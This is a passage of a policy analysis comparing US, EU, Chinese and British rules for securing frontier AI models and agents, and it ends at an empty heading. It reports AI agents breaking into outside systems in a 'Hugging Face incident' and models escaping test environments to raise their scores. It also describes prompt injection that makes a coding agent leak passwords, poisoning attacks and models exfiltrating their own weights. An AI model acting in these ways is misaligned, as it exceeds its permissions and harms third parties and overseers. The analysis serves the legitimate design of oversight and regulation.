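The computing threshold matches the main one in President Biden's 2023 order, but the new duties would not depend on a stretched reading of the Defense Production Act.

The forty-person company that sells a coding agent would fall outside the bill, because it rents its model. The bill would cover the developer that trained the model, even if that developer refused all government work. The bill is less clear about a small company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it. The original training run counts towards the 10^26 operations, but a court would have to decide whether the small company had itself "trained" a frontier model.

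A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep the rules from applying to ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Security, testing and reports

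Under the bill, a large developer must explain in its framework how it protects its nonpublic weights from unauthorised change or transfer. The bill lists no specific controls, such as encryption or limits on staff access, but it requires the developer to follow its published framework. It also gives the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements could become a true baseline for protecting weights. The Banks–Gillibrand bill on Pentagon contractors has no such baseline.

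The developer must also explain in its framework how it tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The annual auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report, as it could under the September accord.

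For very large developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a strange test for security, because a model expected to bring great advances in medicine might pass with poorly guarded weights, even if better protection would cost very little. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution whose cost was reasonable for the risk it removed.

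Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", a term that includes any theft of a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model. The 72 hours would start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a developer's AI agents broke into another company on 1 March and the developer noticed on 8 March, the report would be due on 11 March. The bill sets no standard for how quickly a developer must notice an incident.

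The report would go confidentially to the under secretary. The bill doesn't require a developer whose agents broke into a company to notify that company, although the company could file its own report.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The phrase surely covers hundreds of agents breaking into Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it covers one coding agent that uses an old password to change a second program. The bill doesn't expressly give the under secretary power to define the phrase, so after *Loper Bright* a judge could easily disagree with the department's reading.

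Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment its developer has set for it. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), he wanted the addition because of the Hugging Face incident. He also pushed for a committee markup in September, at which members would amend the bill and vote on it.

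The July text requires developers to protect the weights from theft and to report a loss of control afterwards, but it does not explicitly require them to keep a model under test off the open internet. A short addition to the list of framework topics would do much to fix this, because the under secretary must set minimum requirements for every topic on the list. Given what happened at Hugging Face, those requirements might include isolated test networks, logs that the agents cannot reach, and an alarm that alerts a person when an agent contacts an outside system.

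### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The US attorney general would enforce the rules, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforce them too.

The bill does less to fund an enforcer. Large developers would pay fees that cover only the cost of the registry, so Congress would have to find other money for the staff who write the regulations, license verifiers and read incident reports.

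Much also depends on the under secretary's willingness to act. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department licenses the first one, so it would never begin if the department licensed none. State attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write but does not have to. The framework duty depends less on the under secretary, because it starts one year after enactment even if the minimum requirements are late.

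Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not meet that threshold unless it threatened much greater harm. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

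Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers facing such a restriction would therefore get a hearing within weeks and could challenge a final order in court. When the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model in 2026, the legal basis was unclear. LawAI, a legal research institute, cited what appears to be the same episode as proof that the country needed a "legally sound" way to deal with such risks. Officials could still act on other grounds, so a president might avoid section 8 by describing the danger differently.

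### Two attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly by listing what states may not do, with or without setting its own rules in the same area.

Supporters of pre-emption failed twice in Congress in 2025. The Senate kept a ban on state AI laws out of that summer's tax and spending bill, and in December negotiators left pre-emption out of the defence act for fiscal 2026. MeriTalk reported that President Trump then promised an executive order, writing that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI. The order, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' broadband grants.

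The defence act could have voided state laws as soon as it took effect. An executive order can't, because the president has no general power to cancel a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. It could argue that a state law overburdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states. Officials can threaten to withhold grants only to the extent that Congress has let them attach conditions to the money. The order may discourage legislators from passing new laws, but a company that ignored an existing state law because of the order would be taking a serious risk.

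Obernolte and Trahan have tried to offer pre-emption of state laws in exchange for federal duties. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws on developers, including three on frontier models.

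The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law with no end date, but only on outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

The clause has several weaknesses.

- It would apply to developers of any size, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require a smaller developer to report a stolen model, and nor would the bill.
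- It would take effect at once, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. California would lose its rules before the federal ones replaced them.
- It forbids only "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors name laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, but judges might give more weight to the bill's own wording.

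A state law that only required developers to protect their weights to a set standard might survive, since it would not require disclosures, audits or reports. But existing state laws rely mostly on those three methods.

### The duties at stake in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are the two best-known state laws on frontier developers. New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

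| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages after enactment |
| Security of weights | Large developers publish their practices and follow them | Largely the same | The same, with minimum requirements set by regulation |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

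The table understates the difference in how the two measures treat theft of model weights. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model without causing such harm, the developer would not have to tell California about the theft itself, but under the FRONTIER Act it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The federal bill is also stronger on penalties for late reports.

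California has the advantage that its duties already exist. A developer that publishes a security framework and then ignores it can face a penalty there today, regardless of federal action.

### The bill's position in Congress

House leaders referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September, and neither chamber appears to have passed it since. None of the eleven AI bills that did clear committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the November elections had by then "essentially shut".

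Like the defence bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but state laws would still differ. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

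Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a reason to write a light-touch law that addresses core concerns. On that view, a requirement to report stolen weights looks easier to pass than provisions for licensed verifiers or emergency orders.

### One law, state laws or more time

Supporters of a single federal law say that companies can't build one model to fifty sets of rules. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House also says states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security. The argument for uniform rules is strong for incident reports, since a developer responding to a break-in should not have to complete several different forms.

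The state laws so far are similar enough that a company reporting within 72 hours would meet the deadlines in both California and New York. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The case for pre-emption therefore depends mainly on what other states might pass later.

Supporters of letting states regulate AI security can point out that states have passed laws while Congress has not, and that state officials can still enforce those laws when a president loses interest in enforcement. But states lack the NSA's knowledge of who is trying to steal models, and one large state can set rules that affect people in other states, who can't vote for its legislature.

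Congress could largely address both concerns by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed, as it did for the privacy of medical records. Companies would still face some differences between state rules, but no state could fall below the minimum. LawAI opposed the June draft as written but said that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

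The argument for waiting is that rules written in a year or two would be better. NIST is still drafting its guidance on agents, and the audits under the September accord should produce some evidence in 2027. A hasty law that pre-empts the states could also lock in a mistake nationwide.

Waiting would postpone security requirements for longer than it seems to, because the FRONTIER Act has long delays built in. If a president signed it on 30 June 2027, the minimum requirements would be due on 27 December 2027 and the first frameworks on 30 June 2028. If the department licensed its first verifier in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, two months into the next presidency. Congress could take longer over the detailed standards and still pass a duty to report stolen weights and escaped agents now, since that duty does not depend on NIST finishing its work.

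## Security duties in general legislation in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both impose security duties on companies by statute, whether or not the companies sell to the government. The statutes define these duties broadly and leave the technical detail to standards bodies or regulators. The EU wrote several duties specifically for AI, but the broadest do not apply until December 2027. China relies on a general cybersecurity law that already binds AI companies, although the law's one article on AI imposes no duties on them.

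### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its requirements apply only to two groups of "high-risk" systems, which the act defines largely by their purpose. The first group is systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or helping to run the electricity supply safely. The second is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

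Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the system must withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must take measures against several kinds of attack where appropriate. For an agent that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

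- In data poisoning, an attacker plants fake CVs in the training data so that the agent learns to favour a certain phrase.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider uses in training.
- An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with invisible text that raises its score.
- In a confidentiality attack, someone extracts secrets from the model, such as details of earlier applicants.

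The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the duty has an element of proportionality, since the measures only have to suit the risks and circumstances. That makes the article adaptable, but a provider can't tell from the text how much protection is enough.

The articles around Article 15 cover measures that Congress left out of sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 US defence act. A high-risk system must keep automatic logs, and the people who oversee it must be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. The list of high-risk uses does not include paying invoices or writing code, so the invoice-paying agent would get none of this protection. Article 15 can therefore exclude an agent with access to a company's whole bank account even though it covers one that only sorts CVs.

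### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

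A voluntary code of practice, written for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" might mean. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, the second to fourth cover risk assessment, and the fifth and sixth cover measures to reduce risk.

The sixth commitment deals with security. A developer that signs the chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outside criminals and its own staff. It must protect unreleased weights through measures such as encryption, access limits and background checks. The chapter also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat and calls for developers to isolate models so that they can't copy their own weights out of the company. Neither section 1513 nor the published description of the September accord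 mentions this danger. A model is exempt from the commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Signatories of the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. This deadline is longer than the 72 hours in the American proposals, but developers in Europe are already supposed to meet it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

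A developer that does not sign a code of practice still has to obey Article 55 and show in some other way that its security is adequate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". It says developers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has found adequate, but it removes the Commission's power to make such a code binding on everyone.

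Article 55 would apply less clearly to a case like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, because the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the agents ran on a model that was already on the market, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could probably ask how OpenAI had secured the model. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the duty had not yet begun.

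### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's second statute, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers far more AI agents because it applies to "products with digital elements" whatever their purpose. These are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer must sell them without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. The manufacturer must then fix flaws for as long as it expects customers to use the product, normally at least five years.

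Those requirements start on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer's duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting or a severe incident that affects the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). It notifies both a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one online platform.

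The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available for a vulnerability, and a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

The platform could attract attackers for the same reason as the vulnerability clearinghouse in President Trump's June order. The act lets a national team delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional cases. In December 2025, the European Commission set out the conditions for such delays.

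### One coding agent under both acts

If the forty-person company sells its coding agent in Europe as a program that customers install on their own computers, the agent is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If customers could use it only through a website, it would generally fall outside the act, which covers a manufacturer's remote services only when they support a product. Both EU laws exclude systems made exclusively for defence, so neither would protect an army that bought a military version.

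At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company learns that attackers have hidden instructions in public software projects. The agent has followed these instructions and sent customers' passwords to a stranger. The early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a protective measure is available, even if it isn't a complete fix. If on 10 March the company stops the agent from opening password files, the report is due on 24 March.

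Suppose instead that the agent uses an old password to change the wrong program, with no attacker involved. Nobody has exploited a vulnerability, so the first trigger does not apply. The second might apply, because the act defines an incident by its effect on the security of data and functions, whether or not anyone intended harm. The company would have to decide within a day whether the incident was severe enough to report.

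From 11 December 2027, the company must also meet the product requirements. It can assess the agent itself, since the act requires an outside assessment only for certain listed products, such as firewalls. It must choose components from other suppliers carefully and tell a component's maker about any vulnerability it finds. If the rented model counts as a component, the second duty would partly fill the gap left by the Banks–Gillibrand bill, which would not require the small company to tell the model's developer about a fault. The duty to repair flaws may be harder to meet, because the developer could retire the model long before five years have passed.

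If the company adapts the agent to rank applicants for programming jobs, the agent becomes a high-risk system, and Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets that act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 does not count as meeting the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the company would still have to show that the agent ranks applicants reliably.

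The AI Act also gives the company some leverage over the developer of the model it rents. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaching this duty. Section 1513 of the US defence act gives the company no comparable leverage.

A customer can also change an agent's legal status. If a firm buys an ordinary coding agent and starts using it to rank job applicants, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system. The seller must then cooperate with the firm, unless the seller had clearly specified that the agent was not to be turned into a high-risk system, as most sellers presumably will in their terms.

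### The new dates and the missing standards

Article 15 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments were published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

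| Duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the most capable models (AI Act, Article 55) | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Reports on exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Security of high-risk systems with listed uses (AI Act, Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
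| Security requirements for products (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Security of high-risk AI in regulated products (AI Act, Article 15) | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the limit in each row is the higher of the two amounts. Under Article 15, small and medium-sized companies face the lower amount, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms. If the forty-person company has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine is €180,000. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such rule, so the same company's formal limit is €15 million, although authorities must take its size into account. However, the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

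The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report is already law, but until December 2027 authorities apparently cannot use the act's own fines to punish late reporting. ComplexDiscovery lists the parts of the act that apply before then, and the article on fines is not among them.

The legislators gave late technical standards as a main reason for the postponement. The Commission asks European standards bodies to turn a broad legal requirement into technical specifications. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement. A company can use another method, but must then prove that the method meets the requirement.

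The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025. More than a year later, the Omnibus still described their delay as a threat to the rules' effectiveness. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies need the standards to turn legal requirements into working procedures. ETSI, one of the European standards bodies, has turned Britain's voluntary code into a standard for AI security, but following it does not bring the legal presumption.

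Because of the postponement, the two acts' main security requirements now start nine days apart, so the maker of a new high-risk product can prepare a single set of evidence for both. Under the old timetable, Article 15 would have applied to the listed uses sixteen months earlier, before most companies had done any work on the Cyber Resilience Act.

It also lets older systems avoid Article 15 for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For an agent, replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. A provider might therefore keep an old model for longer than is safe, because switching to one that resists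 prompt injection better would make all the duties apply.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The Omnibus splits supervision according to who built the model. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. National authorities supervise most others. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent that used its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the forty-person company's agent, which uses another company's model.

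The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises and order a company to keep its records. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept promises from a company under investigation and make them binding. A developer could be fined for breaking such a promise, but would mainly risk embarrassment if it broke the September accord with the White House.

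The legislators told the Commission to give the office enough staff with technical expertise to use these powers, but left the number to the ordinary budget.

### The dispute over whether the AI Act covers agents

Legislators negotiated most of the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and its security articles do not mention them. People disagree about whether duties written for systems with a fixed purpose work for agents, which can take on almost any task. Few people dispute that an agent is an AI system, since the act's definition covers machines that operate with some autonomy and influence "physical or virtual environments".

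The Future Society, a policy non-profit, concluded in 2025 that the act governs agents, although its drafters had not designed it for them. On this view, Article 55 covers the models inside the most powerful agents, and the high-risk rules cover agents in sensitive jobs. The Omnibus supports this reading. It describes the high-risk requirements as addressing "unpredictable model behaviour" as well as attacks by third parties. It also adds a list of codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to examine. One code for emerging technologies includes "Agentic AI", and there would be no reason to approve assessors for agents if the act did not cover them.

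Sceptics can reply that the code imposes no duty on agent developers. Parliament and the member states reopened the act in 2026, when agents were already common, and did not require separate identities or least privilege for them. They also continued to define the high-risk category by a system's purpose. A general agent with access to email, files and payments has no single purpose, and its provider can keep it out of the category by ruling out the listed uses.

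Prompt injection falls under Article 15's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, but it fits less neatly into the article's list of attacks. The closest entry is an input that makes the model commit a mistake, and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. This should not be a serious obstacle, because the list is not exhaustive.

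An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker is harder to cover under the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates Article 15's two duties by cause, with robustness covering unintended failures and cybersecurity covering deliberate attacks. On this reading, the agent's behavior is a robustness problem. But Article 55, which covers the most capable models, requires cybersecurity and doesn't mention robustness. A regulator would have to rely on the broader duty to reduce systemic risk, which includes loss of control under the code of practice.

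The supporters seem right about the AI Act's scope, but the sceptics also seem right that it is of limited use for ordinary agents. The Cyber Resilience Act fills much of the gap for agents that companies sell as installed products. Neither act sets a detailed security baseline for online agents without a high-risk use.

### China's article on AI and the duties around it

China has no equivalent of the AI Act. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, but that no national statute specific to AI yet existed. For now, security duties for AI systems come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017.

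China's legislature amended that law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI, which led to a new Article 20. In CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article places no duties on companies, because every sentence in it has the state as its subject.

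The law's older duties do bind companies. They apply to "network operators", a term that covers almost any business that runs a network or provides a service over one. If the forty-person company offered its coding agent as an online service in China, it would have to do the following:

- name a person responsible for security, take technical measures against intrusion and encrypt data where appropriate;
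- record network activity and keep the logs for at least six months;
- fix security flaws in its product immediately, tell its users and report the flaws to the authorities;
- prepare an emergency plan and report security incidents.

Several of these duties are stricter for networks where a successful attack would do more damage, as graded on a five-level scale. Operators of critical infrastructure have further duties, including a security test every year. An agent that exposes customers' passwords would plainly have a security flaw, although the legislators did not write these duties for agents.

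The amendments raised the fines, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). An operator that neglects its basic duties receives a warning and an order to correct the problem, and may also be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to comply, or if its neglect harms cybersecurity, the maximum rises to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). The fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) only for the most severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. That is a small sum for a frontier developer and far below the European limits.

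Provincial authorities can also summon a company's head for an interview if they find a significant risk, and the company must then fix it. A manager directly responsible for an exceptionally severe failure can be fined up to 1 million yuan, which may influence managers more than a larger fine on the company would.

### Binding measures and standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adds detail through its own measures, sometimes issued jointly with other ministries. These measures bind companies without a vote in the legislature.

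The most important Chinese rules for AI are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and these assessments deal as much with forbidden content as with hacking. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff generally falls outside the measures, however much access the agent has.

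Since November 2025, an ordinary network operator in China has had four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, compared with 24 hours for a first warning under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under Chinese rules from 2021, the maker of a network product has two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU requires a report only if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, so it collects fewer reports, and the collection is less attractive to spies.

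Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards have legal force because the Cybersecurity Law requires networks and products to meet them. Recommended standards are voluntary in principle, but regulators can use them to judge applications. Regulators use the basic security standard for generative AI services in this way, so a developer that ignored it would risk being unable to launch its service.

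Chinese regulators enforce the rules on generative AI. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes special enforcement actions by the CAC's Shanghai office in late 2025. Companies therefore have a reason to take even informal guidance seriously, because the office that issues it may later inspect them.

### What China wrote about agents in 2026

On 8 May, the CAC and China's economic planning commission and industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first in China to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right.

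| Date in 2026 | Document | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Three ministries' guidelines on agents | No |
| June | Seven national standards on connecting agents | Apparently not |
| July | Industry pact on agents and personal data | Only as a promise |
| September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No |
| November | Industry convention on developing agents | Only as a promise |

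The May guidelines define an agent by its ability to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. According to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, they treat security as a "bottom-line" requirement and call for tools to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. But they mostly set out what officials should support, and they "encourage" companies to follow the standards. They are also part of a campaign to spread the technology, with a target of over 70 per cent uptake of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises Caixin's analysis.

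The guidelines support mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. These standards would bind companies once the government issued them. The guidelines refer only to the "promotion and application" of standards on how agents connect, which suggests that those standards are voluntary.

The June standards belong to that second group. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported that they give agents a unified identity system. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes all seven as covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and use tools. China therefore had national standards on agent identity while NIST was still planning its practice guide. The standards seem mainly intended to let different companies'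 agents work together.

The most detailed security document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, prepared it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September. It lists four groups of risks for agents: abuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, attacks on the tools they use, and corruption or theft of their memory. An appendix covers how to manage those risks.

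The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and launch a cyberattack by itself, even if nobody has attacked it. It cites reports of models that escaped their test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, a description that closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. This part of the framework is much clearer about agents than Article 15 is, but a company would not break any law by ignoring it.

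The two industry documents are also voluntary. Baidu was among the companies in the July pact on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the November convention's twenty founding organisations, which include Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. The convention's eight measures include stronger security defences, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its members, like the signatories of the September accord in Washington, have a reason to please their government.

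### How each system changes its detail

Suppose the EU and China both decide to require every commercial AI agent to have an identity separate from its user's. The Chinese government could do this by issuing a mandatory national standard. The Cybersecurity Law already requires products to meet such standards, so the duty and the penalties would apply as soon as the standard took effect. China recently used a mandatory standard to supply the technical rules for labelling AI-generated content. It took effect in September 2025, on the same day as a regulator's measure on labelling.

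In the EU, the natural way to set such a requirement would be through a standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, which already requires products to control access. Standards bodies would have to agree on the text, and the Commission would have to accept it and publish the reference. Companies could still use another method if they showed that it worked equally well. Parliament would not need to vote, but the process can be slow, as the delays to the AI standards show. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

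The Commission can also change certain parts of the AI Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, through delegated acts. Parliament and the member states' council normally have three months to object, and either can withdraw the power. The Commission could not use delegated acts to rewrite Article 15 or move its starting date. That required the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the legislators finished about eight months later.

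China's method is faster, and its rules can follow the technology more closely. But the method gives companies less protection against a bad rule, because the CAC guides the drafting of standards, writes measures and enforces them. In the EU, a company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine from the AI Office. A company with doubts about a Chinese standard would probably be wiser to raise them privately with the regulator.

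## Governments that began with voluntary codes: the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia

The United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia all began with voluntary security advice for companies. The UK has already turned one such code, on internet-connected household devices, into law, and in January 2025 it began the same process with its AI code. Singapore has written detailed guidance on AI agents but does not appear to have made any of it compulsory. Australia dropped a plan for binding AI rules in December 2025, and about six months later an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health portals.

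### How a device code became law

In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, largely by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock large websites offline. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for companies that make connected consumer devices.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code.

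Only three of the thirteen guidelines became law.

| Guideline in the 2018 code | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| No default passwords | Each device has a unique password, or the user sets one |
| A policy for handling reports of flaws | The maker publishes a contact point and tells people when to expect a reply |
| Keep software updated | The maker publishes the minimum period for which it will supply security updates |

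The rule on updates is much weaker than the guideline behind it. A maker that promised one month of updates, and stated this clearly, would comply.

The other ten guidelines stayed voluntary. They advise makers to:

- store passwords and keys securely;
- encrypt communications;
- switch off functions that an attacker could use and the owner doesn't need;
- check that nobody has altered the device's software;
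- protect personal data;
- keep the device working through power and network failures;
- watch usage data for signs of an attack;
- let owners delete their data easily;
- make installation and maintenance simple;
- check the data that the device receives.

Data protection law covers some of the same ground on personal data, but it did so before the code existed.

An inspector can check the three legal requirements with the device, its packaging and the maker's website, but checking whether a camera's encryption is sound takes a laboratory. If Britain picked requirements for an AI law in the same way, a published contact point for reporting flaws would be an easy choice, while resistance to prompt injection would probably stay in guidance.

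The act lets ministers add requirements by regulation, without a new statute. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Importers and shops also have duties, which matters because many makers are abroad. Under the regulations, a maker that follows the relevant parts of the standard EN 303 645 counts as meeting the password and reporting rules.

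Poor uptake of the code helped the case for a law. An annual industry survey found that fewer than one in five device makers had a public channel for reporting flaws in 2020, two years after the government asked them to set one up.

Like the United Kingdom, Australia began with a voluntary code of thirteen principles, which it published in 2020. Its Cyber Security Act 2024 made the same three requirements compulsory from 4 March 2026. Singapore introduced a voluntary security label for devices in October 2020, then made its lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers six months later. It could move that fast because its telecoms regulator already had to approve routers before they went on sale.

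### The British AI code

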